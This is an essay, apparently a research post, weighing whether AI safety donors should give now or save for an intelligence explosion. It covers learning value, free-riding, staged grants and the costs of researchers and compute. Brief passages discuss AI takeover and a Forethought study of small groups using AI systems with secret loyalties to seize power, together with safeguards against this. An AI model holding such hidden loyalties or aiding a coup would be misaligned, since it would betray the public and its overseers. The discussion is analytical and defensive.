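
Christiano acknowledged that his own argument had this problem, since donors would mostly stop learning if they all stopped giving. He argued that a small share of activities, such as charity evaluation and strategy research, produced most of the learning, so donors should fund those fully and delay the rest. He even thought that getting information faster was worth more than the money it cost. That advice is harder to follow in AI safety than in global health. Donors can distribute bednets without learning much about them, whereas a young research group's ordinary work also tests whether its approach has any promise.

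Donors also affect how much evidence charities produce. Julia Wise, in *Giving now vs. later*, points out that rewarding charities that can demonstrate their results encourages other charities to demonstrate theirs, and that donors can't simply wait for charities to improve. Donors also need to learn how to give well. Manifund's reply to MacAskill argues that giving now provides practice and grants to evaluate in hindsight, and that going quickly from small sums to huge ones tends not to work well. A donor who plans to give away billions around 2030 probably can't get that practice by watching others give.

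### Waiting for other donors to find out

If somebody has to go first, each donor would prefer it to be someone else. Take two donors with equal sums, perfect evidence after a year, and a 15% fall in the quality of opportunities. Each donor's good per dollar depends on what the other does:

| | Other donor funds B now | Other donor waits |
|---|---|---|
| Fund B now | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Wait | 1.36 | 0.88 |

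Waiting is the better choice if the other donor funds B, but not if the other donor also waits. If they can't communicate and both reason in the same way, each funds B with probability of about one third. There is then a 45% chance that both wait and nobody funds B, which is the worst result in the table.

Economists have studied this situation. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) analyses several players who repeatedly choose between a safe option and a risky one that might be better, and who can see one another's results. Because everyone learns from each trial, players are tempted to leave the trials to others. But a player may also experiment more now, because doing so brings forward useful experiments by others. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies a version where successes arrive at random times, and finds that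 free-riding leads to too little experimentation whenever players base their choices only on current beliefs about the risky option.

The shortfall in experimentation can be large. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) shows that when results are public, two players who take turns will together tolerate only as many failures as one player would alone, even though both benefit from the knowledge. To illustrate with the paper's formulas, suppose a trial costs 1, a promising project succeeds a fifth of the time and pays 10, and a hopeless one never succeeds. The project has an even chance of being promising, and players discount each later round by 10%. The players give up after five failures in total, but seven would be best for the pair.

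If each player can see the other's choices but not the results, they may instead experiment too much. A player whose trials have failed can keep experimenting, which leads the other to suspect a success and encourages it to experiment too. Renault and colleagues find that in equilibria where players don't randomise, the amount of experimentation is between one and two times the social optimum. A funder who publicly renews a grant while keeping its doubts private might similarly lead other donors to fund B for longer than the evidence justifies.

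I expect free-riding to be weaker in AI safety than in these models, whose players care only about their own payoffs. Donors who want AI to go well also benefit from each other's successes. If both donors in the table cared about their combined total, the chance that both waited would drop from 45% to about 11%, and a phone call between them could remove most of that remaining chance. Free-riding is still a problem for donors who want credit, disagree about what matters or don't know of each other.

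Investigating a charity also has a cost. Andreoni (2006), in *Leadership Giving in Charitable Fund-Raising*, models donors who can pay to learn a project's quality. A donor who pays wants the others to overestimate the project's quality so that they give more, so only an unusually large gift convinces them. The richest donor makes this gift first because it is the smallest sacrifice for them. If donors' costs of investigating differ and are private, each delays in the hope that another will pay. Krasteva and Yildirim (2015), in *Information, Competition, and the Quality of Charities*, likewise find that too few donors pay to be informed.

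Coefficient Giving looks a lot like Andreoni's rich leader. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went this year to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that Coefficient will be its only funder at first, and that it hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown success. Later donors will therefore see a track record that Coefficient paid for, and that might not have existed if Coefficient had waited too.

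Even when donors have nothing left to learn, they may delay in the hope that someone else will give first. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes Alice and Bob, who would each fill a charity's whole funding gap. Whoever learns of the other's plan first can keep their money for something else, so both have a reason to hide their plans and stall. In 2014, GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, addressed this by announcing Good Ventures' grants before the season when most individuals give. When a private donor planned to give $1 million to a charity known as SCI, GiveWell calculated that SCI would end up with $6.3 million if GiveWell exploited the information and $7.3 million if the donor had kept quiet. It set the target halfway between, at $6.8 million, so that donors would not regret being open. Large AI safety funders could remove this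 reason for delay by making similar commitments.

### Small grants as tests

A donor can fund a small test of B and hold back the rest of her money until she sees the result. Suppose she has $1 million, nobody else will fund B, and a $50,000 grant is enough to reveal which kind of organisation it is. The grant itself does 52,000 units of good in expectation. If opportunities get 20% worse over the year, the remaining $950,000 does 1.6 × 0.8 units per dollar, and the total is about 1.27 million. Giving everything now would do 1.04 million. Holding everything back would do only 0.83 million, because without the grant she would learn nothing about B.

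The test is worth even more if other donors see the result. If it guides $10 million of other people's money next year, and they would otherwise have backed B on the same weak evidence she had, it adds up to 5.6 million units before any decline. That is about a hundred times the direct effect of the grant. She can't claim full credit if someone else would have run the test anyway, and she gets no credit if the other donors ignore the result. Still, an altruistic donor has a good reason to go early because others can use what she learns, even though this tempts a selfish donor to wait. The reason is stronger with so much new money expected.

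Tests can be very cheap. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes 77 grants averaging about $650, mostly for computing power and access to AI models. Recipients used them to run evaluations, train small models and repeat earlier safety research. BlueDot then expanded the program, so the grants also tested the program.

However, a $650 grant mostly shows whether someone can finish a small project. It can't show whether they could run a team of forty. Some work also can't be tested on a small scale. A tenth of a lobbying campaign, for example, may achieve nothing, and the donor may learn nothing from it. Test grants also take up grantmakers' time, which is already scarce. Ten $50,000 tests may need more staff hours than one $5 million grant.

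Instead of waiting, a donor can split a large grant into stages, though how well this works depends heavily on the conditions. Of Resolution's $160 million, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on its success in hiring and its need for computing power. Resolution mentions no condition about research results. The staging protects Coefficient from paying for staff and computers that Resolution turns out not to need, but the last $52 million could still go to a well-staffed organisation whose approach isn't working. The grant may rely on hiring because a donor can see within a year or so whether it has succeeded.

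### Learning about causes and legal vehicles

The calculation so far covers only the choice between grantees. But some of the most useful things a donor learns are about what kind of work to fund or what legal form the money should take.

Both Christiano and MacAskill recommended donor-advised funds to people who wanted to give later. Besides the tax deduction, MacAskill liked that a donor can't later spend the money on themselves, because the fund pays out only to registered charities. In an online discussion about whether shareholders in AI companies should give now, one donor said they had put a good part of their wealth into such a fund the year before, having heard no warnings against it. They had since come to think that the best opportunities were not 501(c)(3) charities, so the fund couldn't pay for them. The donor saw this as a reason for caution about giving now, since this year's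 favourite cause might look just as mistaken in a year, but they didn't think it outweighed the arguments for doing so.

Another participant drew the opposite lesson, arguing that the donor had only put off the choice and hadn't tried to make a donation. Someone looking for the best grant that year would have had to learn more about the field, and might have noticed the political opportunities in time. A third participant added that donors will be wiser next year mainly because of what people do in the meantime, and that more spending leads to more of that activity.

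The second reading seems closer to the truth to me, at least about how the mistake happened. The donor lost out by giving up flexibility before learning what it was worth. *Dollars in political giving are less fungible than you might think* makes the related argument that money restricted to charitable uses is much less effective at influencing politics than unrestricted money. One suggested remedy was a swap, in which the donor's fund supports a charity that someone else favours and that person gives unrestricted money to an advocacy group. But it may be hard to find people with unrestricted money who would rather support charities, because most AI safety money is already charitable.

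A participant in the same discussion used made-up numbers to show how much the chance of changing your mind could matter. Suppose $1 for your favourite project now is worth as much to you as $1.70 for it in a year. Because you may like something else better by then, $1.40 that you can spend on anything is as good as $1.70 reserved for that project. Waiting is then better if you expect a return above 40%, rather than the 70% you would need if you couldn't change your mind.

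Measured in V, a dollar tied to the project loses 41% of its value in a year, and a free dollar loses 29%. The freedom to switch makes next year's dollar worth 21% more, slightly less than the 26% gain from the three-quarters-reliable evidence about B. This donor should still give now unless their investments are earning extraordinarily high returns. If the money is in a donor-advised fund and the new favourite is an advocacy group, the freedom to switch is worth nothing and the required return is 70% again.

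### Evidence that arrives too late

One year is an optimistic guess at how long it takes to find out whether a safety organisation is any good. The longer the evidence takes, the more opportunities can decline before the donor uses it. For the choice between A and B, ignoring interest, the longest wait that is worth making is:

| Reliability of the evidence | V falls 10% a year | V falls 20% a year | V falls 30% a year |
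|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.1 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 75% | 2.2 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| 60% | 0.8 years | 0.4 years | 0.2 years |

A yearly chance that the money comes too late to matter has the same effect as a fall in V of the same size.

The best evidence tends to be slow. Manifund counts its $143,000 grant to the research group Timaeus in August 2023 as its greatest success, largely because Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which then won the $160 million. That took about three years. At a 20% yearly decline, three years is too long even for perfect evidence, and a large grant is far from perfect evidence. It shows that Coefficient thinks highly of the merged organisation, and nobody yet knows whether its research will make AI safer. (How well early records have predicted later success is a separate matter, which past grants can help to settle.)

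Donors can get evidence sooner, but it is less reliable. A donor might learn within six months whether a group can hire, and within a year whether other researchers use its work. At a 20% yearly decline, waiting six months for 60% reliable evidence yields 1.02 units per dollar, waiting a year for 75% reliable evidence yields 1.05, and waiting three years for perfect evidence yields 0.82, compared with 1.04 for giving immediately. On these numbers, none of the three options justifies holding back the whole sum.

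Deadlines make this worse. If very capable AI arrives in 2030, waiting from 2026 to 2028 for a proper record halves the time B has to use the money, and even perfect evidence would not make up for that loss. One participant in the discussion about AI company shareholders made much the same point, that donors will learn more by waiting but new projects will then have much less time to get going.

Coefficient Giving now acts as if it agrees. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The founder, Jacob Tsimerman, has a track record in mathematics, including a Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours, but the medal is no evidence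 that he can run an institute. Coefficient could have given him a smaller sum and waited a year to see how he did. Based on the table, it seems to have been right not to wait if V is falling by more than about a fifth a year, unless it would have learned much more in that year than a typical track record reveals.

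## The argument for waiting until AI can do the work

Donors might also wait because AI systems could soon do much of the work that grants now pay people to do. MacAskill and Davidson made this case on Forethought's podcast in July 2026, in an informal conversation about early-stage research, according to the episode notes. In late November, Forethought's *William MacAskill* page listed no article on saving for the intelligence explosion, so the argument was public only through the episode and Manifund's account of a draft.

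### What AI labour would change

Today, a research group that receives $100 million has to find researchers and then managers for them, and most good candidates already have jobs. MacAskill and Davidson expect this limit to disappear once AI systems can replace staff. A funder could then buy computing power and run a thousand copies of a capable AI researcher, instead of waiting years for a thousand people to train. Grantmakers' time might also stop being scarce. Manifund quotes MacAskill suggesting that a donor could "offload" the running of a foundation to "some aligned AI". Absorptive capacity would then be far larger, and V would fall more slowly as spending grew.

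They also expect intellectual work to become cheap compared with everything else. For example, they think the patent system would stop making sense, presumably because it grants temporary monopolies on the grounds that inventing is expensive. Donors could use the cheap labour to choose which fields advance first, which Forethought calls "differential intellectual development". Besides biodefence and AI interpretability, these fields could include information security and neglected armchair subjects such as population ethics (how to compare futures that contain different people) and social choice theory (how to turn many people's preferences into one decision).

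AI may not be very good at armchair subjects, even though they look easy to scale up because they need no laboratories. In an article for Forethought on the mathematics of intelligence explosions, Ord notes that much recent AI progress has come from training on tasks with verifiable answers, and that performance may plateau where there are none. For example, a computer can check a proof in social choice theory, but not the claim that a larger population is better.

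Cheaper labour also doesn't automatically make the next dollar worth more. Suppose AI cuts the price of research to a tenth for everyone. Under logarithmic returns, the total good done becomes

ln(10 × S) = ln(10) + ln(S)

The field achieves more, but the marginal dollar is still worth 1/S. Each dollar buys ten times as much research, but each piece of research adds a tenth as much because everyone else is also buying ten times as much. Under square-root returns, V rises by a factor of 3.2. V rises tenfold only for a small donor who pays the new price while everyone else still pays the old one.

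That is why the "crazy philanthropic bargains" in Forethought's notes go to donors who adapt quickly. If returns to research are roughly logarithmic, nearly all of the improvement in V comes from using AI labour before other funders do, and this gain disappears as they catch up.

People also have to check the work. If checking a piece of safety research takes a person a tenth as long as doing it, AI can multiply that person's output by ten at most, however cheap AI gets. The limit probably differs between kinds of research. In an abstract on Forethought's *Our research* page, Cotton-Barratt separates empirical alignment research, which involves designing and running experiments, from conceptual research, which depends on theory and judgement. People can repeat an experiment, but they have a harder time telling whether a theoretical argument about a future AI system is sound. So V may rise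 earlier for empirical work.

### How long donors would have

MacAskill and Davidson want donors to spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, rather than treating human-level AI as a deadline. The length of the explosion therefore matters a lot, and it could be short. In a Forethought article on whether a lack of training data would prevent an intelligence explosion, Davidson gives an example in which AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, then one more month to reach superintelligence. With a data bottleneck, the first stage takes six months and the second takes a month and a half.

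A donor spending $10 billion in those seven and a half months would have to give away about $44 million a day, or more than four $10 million grants. Coefficient Giving took twelve days to approve one initial grant of that size for the mathematicians' institute. Only a foundation run largely by AI could keep up, so the plan depends on donors trusting AI with grantmaking by then.

Spending so quickly would also worsen two of the problems raised in Forethought's notes: overspending attracts grifters and distorts the field. Donors can spot people who are only there for the money by watching what they do over time, which is hard in seven months. A donor giving quickly today faces the same problems on a smaller scale.

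MacAskill's worry about learning that takes real time is more serious. Davidson's article suggests it applies more to skills specific to one role than to common jobs. For a common job, he writes, a thousand people could wear cameras and record their screens for four months, which would give AI about 300 years of experience. Role-specific skills would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow the one person who has them. Davidson guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion driven by software improvements, because once one company in an industry adopts AI, its rivals have to follow.

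In much of AI safety philanthropy, few people know how to do the work, such as starting a research organisation or getting a bill through a committee, and a government that adopts AI slowly doesn't go out of business. Slow adoption by others leaves more cost-effective opportunities for a donor who adopts AI quickly, but it also limits what the donor can achieve if the work needs the cooperation of a regulator or legislature. For example, cheap AI labour could draft a hundred model laws in an afternoon, but legislators might not read any of them.

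Some physical work is also slow. In a comment on Manifund's reply, Denkenberger mentions growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. He thinks the risk of nuclear war and pandemics will be much higher around the arrival of AGI, so society needs to be resilient to them well before then. If he is right, money saved until AGI arrives will come too late to build that resilience, even if AI makes the design work free.

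### What MacAskill would fund now

MacAskill doesn't recommend giving nothing in the meantime. He divides a donor's options into ordinary giving, investing to give more in the coming years, and spending now on things that will let the donor give more, faster and better at the crucial time. He thinks the last option will often look best. It resembles an example in *When should an effective altruist donate?*, where someone who wants to do good first spends four years at a good university.

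*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives more reasons to act early. It argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, that people would face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, and that they can't always leave these challenges to future AI systems. Another Forethought paper recommends speeding up the arrival of AI tools that improve people's judgement or help groups cooperate, by paying for training data, making the tools easier to adopt and securing computing power. Donors can fund this speedup only before the tools arrive, and the paper argues that even a small one could be decisive.

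Manifund replies that ordinary giving and preparatory giving are much the same. A grant to a new organisation pays for this year's research, but it also gives the organisation time to work out what it should do and to earn trust. If so, MacAskill's preference for preparation supports a good deal of ordinary grantmaking. The overlap isn't complete, though, because paying for another year of an established group's research does little to prepare anyone to spend $10 billion in 2030.

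According to Manifund, MacAskill estimates that the good opportunities available now total perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This may explain why the case for waiting is so much weaker for small donors, since someone with $50,000 can put all of it into those opportunities and someone with $20 billion can't. Giving even 5% of $20 billion before the end of 2029, the share that Manifund reports from MacAskill's draft, means giving about $300 million a year.

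### A tenfold return against a tenfold rise in giving

The case for saving assumes investment returns of 10 to 100 times. A commenter on Manifund's post doubted that anyone could count on such returns, and wrote that if they were so easy to get, everybody in a position to follow the advice should launch a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street. The response was that obvious investments such as Anthropic and Nvidia have done very well in the last couple of years, and that a saver doesn't need to beat those to do far better than the market. Manifund objects to saving even if returns are high, because it expects giving to grow even faster than the investments.

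The table shows how much good a small donor does by waiting, as a multiple of the good done by giving now, if the donor's savings grow tenfold and the price of research stays the same.

| Growth in the field's total funding | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 30 times | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 0.01 | 0.32 |

In the first row, all donors' money grows tenfold, as the saver's does. Under logarithmic returns, each dollar then does a tenth as much good, so waiting gains nothing. In the second row, new donors triple the field's funding on top of that tenfold growth. The last row is roughly Manifund's example, where everyone else's giving goes from $1 billion a year to almost $1 trillion.

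The last row probably makes waiting look worse than it is, because Manifund's totals cover different things. A gift of $1 billion is half of this year's funding only if the total is limited to something like AI safety, since Americans give around $600 billion a year to charity, according to Reich in Asterisk. The later trillion includes whatever people with AI wealth might give to any cause, and much of it could go to hospitals or universities. But the second row assumes only that new donors triple total funding, and under logarithmic returns that still makes waiting three times worse than giving now.

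Savings and other people's giving also tend to grow together, because the saver and the future donors own the same kinds of shares. If AI shares rise tenfold, so does the wealth of the competing donors, and if the shares stay flat, the saver gains nothing. A donor who multiplies an average return by an average V will therefore overestimate the value of waiting.

Under square-root returns, a tenfold fall in the price of research due to cheap AI labour multiplies each figure in the right-hand column by 3.2, which brings Manifund's example up to break-even. Under logarithmic returns, the lower price helps only if the donor gets it before others do.

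### 5% or 30 to 50%

The two-period model from earlier can show what each side has to believe. Suppose all donors act together, and b is again how good the later openings are compared with today's, multiplied by the chance that money can still matter. The share they should give in the first period is 1/(1 + b) under logarithmic returns. Under square-root returns, the investment return no longer cancels out, and the share is 1/(1 + b² × R), where R is the factor by which savings grow. With R equal to 10, the values of b that justify each share are:

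| Share given before 2030 | b with logarithmic returns | b with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Whether MacAskill's 5% is extreme or ordinary depends on how fast returns diminish. Under logarithmic returns, it makes sense only if later opportunities are 19 times as good as today's, or 38 times if there is only an even chance that money will still matter. Under square-root returns, they need to be only 1.4 times as good. Manifund's 30 to 50% fits logarithmic returns if later opportunities are about as good as today's or somewhat better. Nobody has measured how fast returns to AI safety spending diminish, and AI labour could make them diminish more slowly by replacing scarce staff.

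However, donors can't act together in this way, because many of the richest can't sell their shares yet. Suppose those who can give today hold a tenth of the group's money. With square-root returns, tenfold growth and later opportunities as good as today's, the whole group should give 9% of its money in the first period. These donors would have to provide all of it, about 90% of what they have. On this reasoning, even giving 30 to 50% would be too little for them.

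This seems to be the best version of Manifund's argument, since it doesn't depend on logarithmic returns. It does depend on the other donors funding the same work. If they mostly choose other causes, or donate the 1 to 1.5% a year that Reich says is typical of wealthy donors, today's donors make up a larger share of those funding this work and should save more. MacAskill and Davidson discuss crowding out by new money, but their advice could make it worse, because large donors who all save for the intelligence explosion will all spend in the same few months.

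Reich argues in Asterisk that if AI brings material abundance within 10 or 20 years, fewer causes will need philanthropic money, which strengthens the case for spending now. This argument applies well to poverty but less well to AI safety, because a rich society can still lose control of its AI systems.

### Whether people will still have influence

Manifund's other main objection is that MacAskill describes a world in which people have already lost influence. To Manifund, waiting until AI is more capable and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. It would rather spend money and expand the use of AI for good while people still have some power and some control over AI.

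A donor would want trustworthy AI before handing over a research budget, but much of that research is meant to find out whether AI is trustworthy. If it isn't, people have to check its work closely, and staffing again limits how much research can be done. This is less of a problem for narrow tasks. Researchers can let an AI run experiments they know how to check long before anyone should let it run a foundation, so some of the gains from cheap labour could arrive while people are still clearly in charge. Those gains may also come well before 2030, since AI can already do many tasks, as Manifund points out.

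Manifund thinks donors can find much more to fund today than MacAskill allows. Its largest example is politics. It says that campaigns will spend $20 billion on the 2026 US election and probably a lot more in 2028, and that having wise leaders in the American government during the intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. But an extra $100 million is only 0.5% of $20 billion, so its effect would be small by Manifund's own rule that impact follows a donor's share of the total, although careful targeting could make it larger. Manifund also suggests giving $100 million to its own regranting programme, or buying Hampshire College. These suggestions show that a donor could spend the money quickly, but not that the last dollar would do as much good as the first.

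In a comment on the forum copy of Manifund's reply, Mowshowitz objects, in effect, that p will be zero if people have already lost and V will be low if they are winning. He calls MacAskill's position "bonkers" and adds that investing in AI in order to give later may speed up what the donor is worried about. He accepts saving for personal use and hedging across possible futures.

He leaves out the case where the outcome is still open during the intelligence explosion and some important work is still short of money. MacAskill's argument depends on that case being likely. Those conditions could well hold for a few months, especially in fields that new donors haven't noticed. But if a donor gives that case a 20% chance and expects saved money to achieve nothing otherwise, then for saving to match giving now, each saved dollar, with its investment growth, must do five times as much good in that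 case as it would today. With tenfold savings, V can't fall by more than half.

### Extinction risk and the spread among good futures

This disagreement is partly about what donors want to achieve. Denkenberger remarked that MacAskill hardly mentions risk in the podcast. Carol N, who wrote Manifund's reply, answered that MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are. If only a narrow range of them is close to the best possible, steering towards that range can matter more than preventing extinction.

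A small example shows how strongly the conclusion depends on this. Suppose the best possible future is worth 1, there is a 20% chance of extinction, and futures in which humanity survives are worth 0.25 on average. Removing all the extinction risk adds 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. Making every surviving future as good as possible adds 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, which is twelve times as much. If surviving futures are instead worth 0.90 on average, removing the risk adds more, 0.18 compared with 0.08. These are the largest possible gains, so a donor also needs to know how much of each gain money can buy.

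A donor focused on preventing extinction has to spend before or during the dangerous period, because money can't prevent an extinction that has already happened and isn't needed once the danger has passed. A donor who cares more about which of the possible good futures comes about can wait longer, and may learn by waiting which choices matter. The 20% chance of extinction reduces the expected value of this donor's savings by only a fifth. Carol N accepts that saving makes a lot more sense on MacAskill's view, because it may be clearer how to influence the future once the intelligence explosion is under way.

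A clearer problem isn't necessarily easier to solve, though. Forethought's podcast also discusses how to prevent a future in which only a privileged few can consult superintelligent AI about their health, money and plans. Once such an elite exists, it can use that advice to protect its position, and even $10 billion may buy an outside donor little influence. Forethought's research on coups describes a similar danger. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use AI to seize power even in an established democracy, partly by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. They recommend that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and that governments buy critical AI from several independent suppliers. These safeguards have to be in place before anyone attempts a coup, which could leave humanity alive but in a much worse future.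 So a donor who cares mainly about the quality of the future still has reason to pay for them now.

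## Price records for researchers, compute and model access

People still do most safety research. Records of what their time, computing power and AI models cost don't go back far. Salary data for AI safety nonprofits start in 2019, and rental prices for Nvidia's H100, a common AI research chip, start in 2023. Only chip purchase prices can be compared with those of the late 2010s. Since 2023, salaries have risen fast, chip rental prices have fallen and then risen again, and the cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen sharply.

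### Researchers' pay

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advertised research scientist jobs at $158,000–365,000 in May 2024. By April 2025 it had split the job in two, with ordinary posts at $158,000–276,000 and senior ones at $276,000–420,000. The 2026 listing for a similar job, *Member of Technical Staff*, gives $285,548–503,116. The midpoint of the salary range rose 51% between 2024 and 2026, so $1 million paid for 3.8 years of a researcher's time in 2024 and 2.5 years in 2026. Another copy of the 2026 listing gives $250,000–450,000, which would make the rise 34%. Some of the rise may also come from METR looking for more senior people.

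Redwood Research pays even more. In May 2026, the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, listed a Redwood post for an empirical researcher at $350,000–850,000 and Redwood operations posts at $200,000–300,000. An undated listing, apparently from Redwood's early years, gave typical pay for operations staff as $100,000–170,000.

Other safety nonprofits pay far less. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety advertised for a research engineer at $140,000–200,000, and FAR.AI's *Research Lead* (2026) offers $170,000–270,000 to someone who will run a team. *Ryan Kidd's quick takes* reports pay from the 2019 to 2023 tax filings of AI safety and effective altruism nonprofits, which Kidd collected while reviewing salaries at the training programme MATS. He found that organisations of similar size paid very different amounts for equivalent roles, and suspected that the main reason was how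 much funding each one had. The most common pay in 2023 was about $178,000, although the filings leave out many people earning under $100,000.

University researchers cost even less. An *Assistant/Associate Project Scientist* at the Innovative Genomics Institute, a University of California post, has a base salary range of $76,700–115,400 for 2026. The job is in gene editing, and the university can pay above its scale to compete for a candidate, so this is only a rough guide to what an academic AI safety group would pay.

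AI companies' base salaries are close to METR's. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) offers $295,000–445,000, and a listing on the job board Jobera gave $320,000–850,000 for an Anthropic research engineer. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with the top AI companies, which seems fair. The main difference is equity. A recruitment vendor's *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026*, crediting Fortune, puts OpenAI's stock awards at an average of $1.5 million per employee per year. If that is right, an OpenAI researcher with an average award earns roughly five times as much as a METR researcher. Resolution pays well above nonprofit and academic norms but says it won't match that equity.

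### Whether higher pay brings in more talent

Donors disagree about whether nonprofits should pay this much. In the online discussion about AI company shareholders, one participant had given up on AI safety work outside the companies because much of it paid under $120,000, while their household would need at least $350,000. Another participant thought doubling the incomes of people on existing projects would be a waste. The reply was that higher pay might lure only a small fraction of the people who make AI more capable, but even that would be many people for a field as small as safety.

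A grantmaker in the same discussion argued for spreading the money more widely. They said they knew many competent people who would gladly work on AI safety for under $50,000 a year. One of their grantees had used £10,000 for six months of study and produced what was then the third most upvoted research on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research. The grantmaker added that whole organisations run on less than the salary of one Bay Area programmer.

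An extra hire costs more than their own salary if everyone else gets a raise. Suppose a group has ten researchers paid $300,000 each and has to raise everyone's pay to $390,000 to attract two more. Its payroll goes from $3 million to $4.68 million, so each new researcher costs $840,000. That could still be a good deal if they would otherwise have been building more powerful AI. If they come from another safety nonprofit, the field gains no researchers, though they may be more useful in the new job.

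Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by competing for them. It doesn't plan to hire or train people who still need a lot of mentoring.

High pay hasn't solved METR's hiring problem. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wants a team many times its current size of 35. She told Business Insider that METR can raise the money but is limited by the supply of people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site.

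The two sides may be talking about different people. A promising beginner in a cheap city can do a lot with £10,000, whereas someone who can lead a team of twenty probably has an offer from an AI company. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations and researchers have published about hiring in the field, also concludes that senior people are scarce, but warns that many of its sources are outdated or unreliable. This evidence supports very high salaries for senior staff much more strongly than for staff in general.

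### The price of a chip-hour

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, publishes an index of the hourly price of renting an H100 GPU. According to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page, the index fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. At those prices, $1 million bought about 151,000 hours in late 2023 and 357,000 in March 2026.

By then, though, many buyers couldn't get chips at short notice. On-demand H100s, which customers rent without a commitment, sold out in February 2026. The price of one-year contracts rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the increase to a surge in demand for AI coding tools and open models, and to new money raised by AI companies.

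Prices kept rising. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median on-demand price of $3.92 in November. That figure isn't directly comparable with the $2.80 because it covers a different set of providers, but individual suppliers also raised their prices. The cloud company Lambda raised its H100 price from $2.99 in 2025 to $3.99 in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, and Amazon raised the price of prepaid blocks of H100 time by 15% between August and October. A group renting on demand now pays about what it would have paid in the second quarter of 2024, when SemiAnalysis recorded $3.90.

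Newer chips do more computing per hour. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI trends, estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing. These figures are based on peak speeds and purchase prices for the chips alone. A small nonprofit that rents chips may benefit much less, since the median rental price of Nvidia's newer B200 is $7.99 an hour, about twice that of the H100.

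### The price of a given ability

Many safety researchers never rent chips and instead pay an AI company for each token its model reads or writes. A token is a chunk of text slightly shorter than a word. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026.

But a token from a better model is worth more, and newer models often use many more tokens to answer a question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates how fast the cost of running a whole benchmark, a standard set of test questions, fell for models with the same score. The cost is the number of tokens each model used multiplied by the price at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, this cost fell by a factor of about 5 a year on a science benchmark and about 12 on a mathematics one. The estimate for software engineering is also about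 5, but it is based on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell much faster, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their later period, their larger sample and the extra tokens that recent models use. Even at their lower rates, an experiment that needs only 2024-level AI now costs very little. If the price kept falling fivefold each year, a researcher who spent $50,000 on model use in May 2024 could repeat the work for under $1,000 in November 2026.

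### The price of working at the frontier

Using the best model available has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. They explain that this can happen even as tokens get cheaper. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the bill rises tenfold. Running some models on the software engineering benchmark costs thousands of dollars, and OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task testing its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles.

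Ord has argued that progress increasingly depends on letting models think for longer, which would impose lasting costs on everyone who uses them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that these costs don't last, because any given ability soon becomes cheap. Researchers who can wait a year can benefit from the lower prices, but METR has to test new models when they come out. Around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Todd noted in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that METR's computing budget was growing very rapidly.

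No nonprofit discussed here can afford to train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's database to track only the most expensive run, and finds that its cost rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about a doubling each year. These runs still cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Resolution has ruled out large training runs even with $160 million, and will use its chips for small and medium-sized experiments.

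A single price index for compute would be misleading. Compared with 2024, $100,000 buys much more for someone repeating an old experiment, about the same for someone renting H100s on demand, and much less for someone testing the newest model on hard tasks.

### Access that money can buy

The simplest way to access a model is through the interface that AI companies sell to the public. A researcher sends text to the model and gets text back, which is enough to test how it behaves but not to see how it works inside. Companies also give some researchers free credits, but ordinary credits provide only the access that any customer has.

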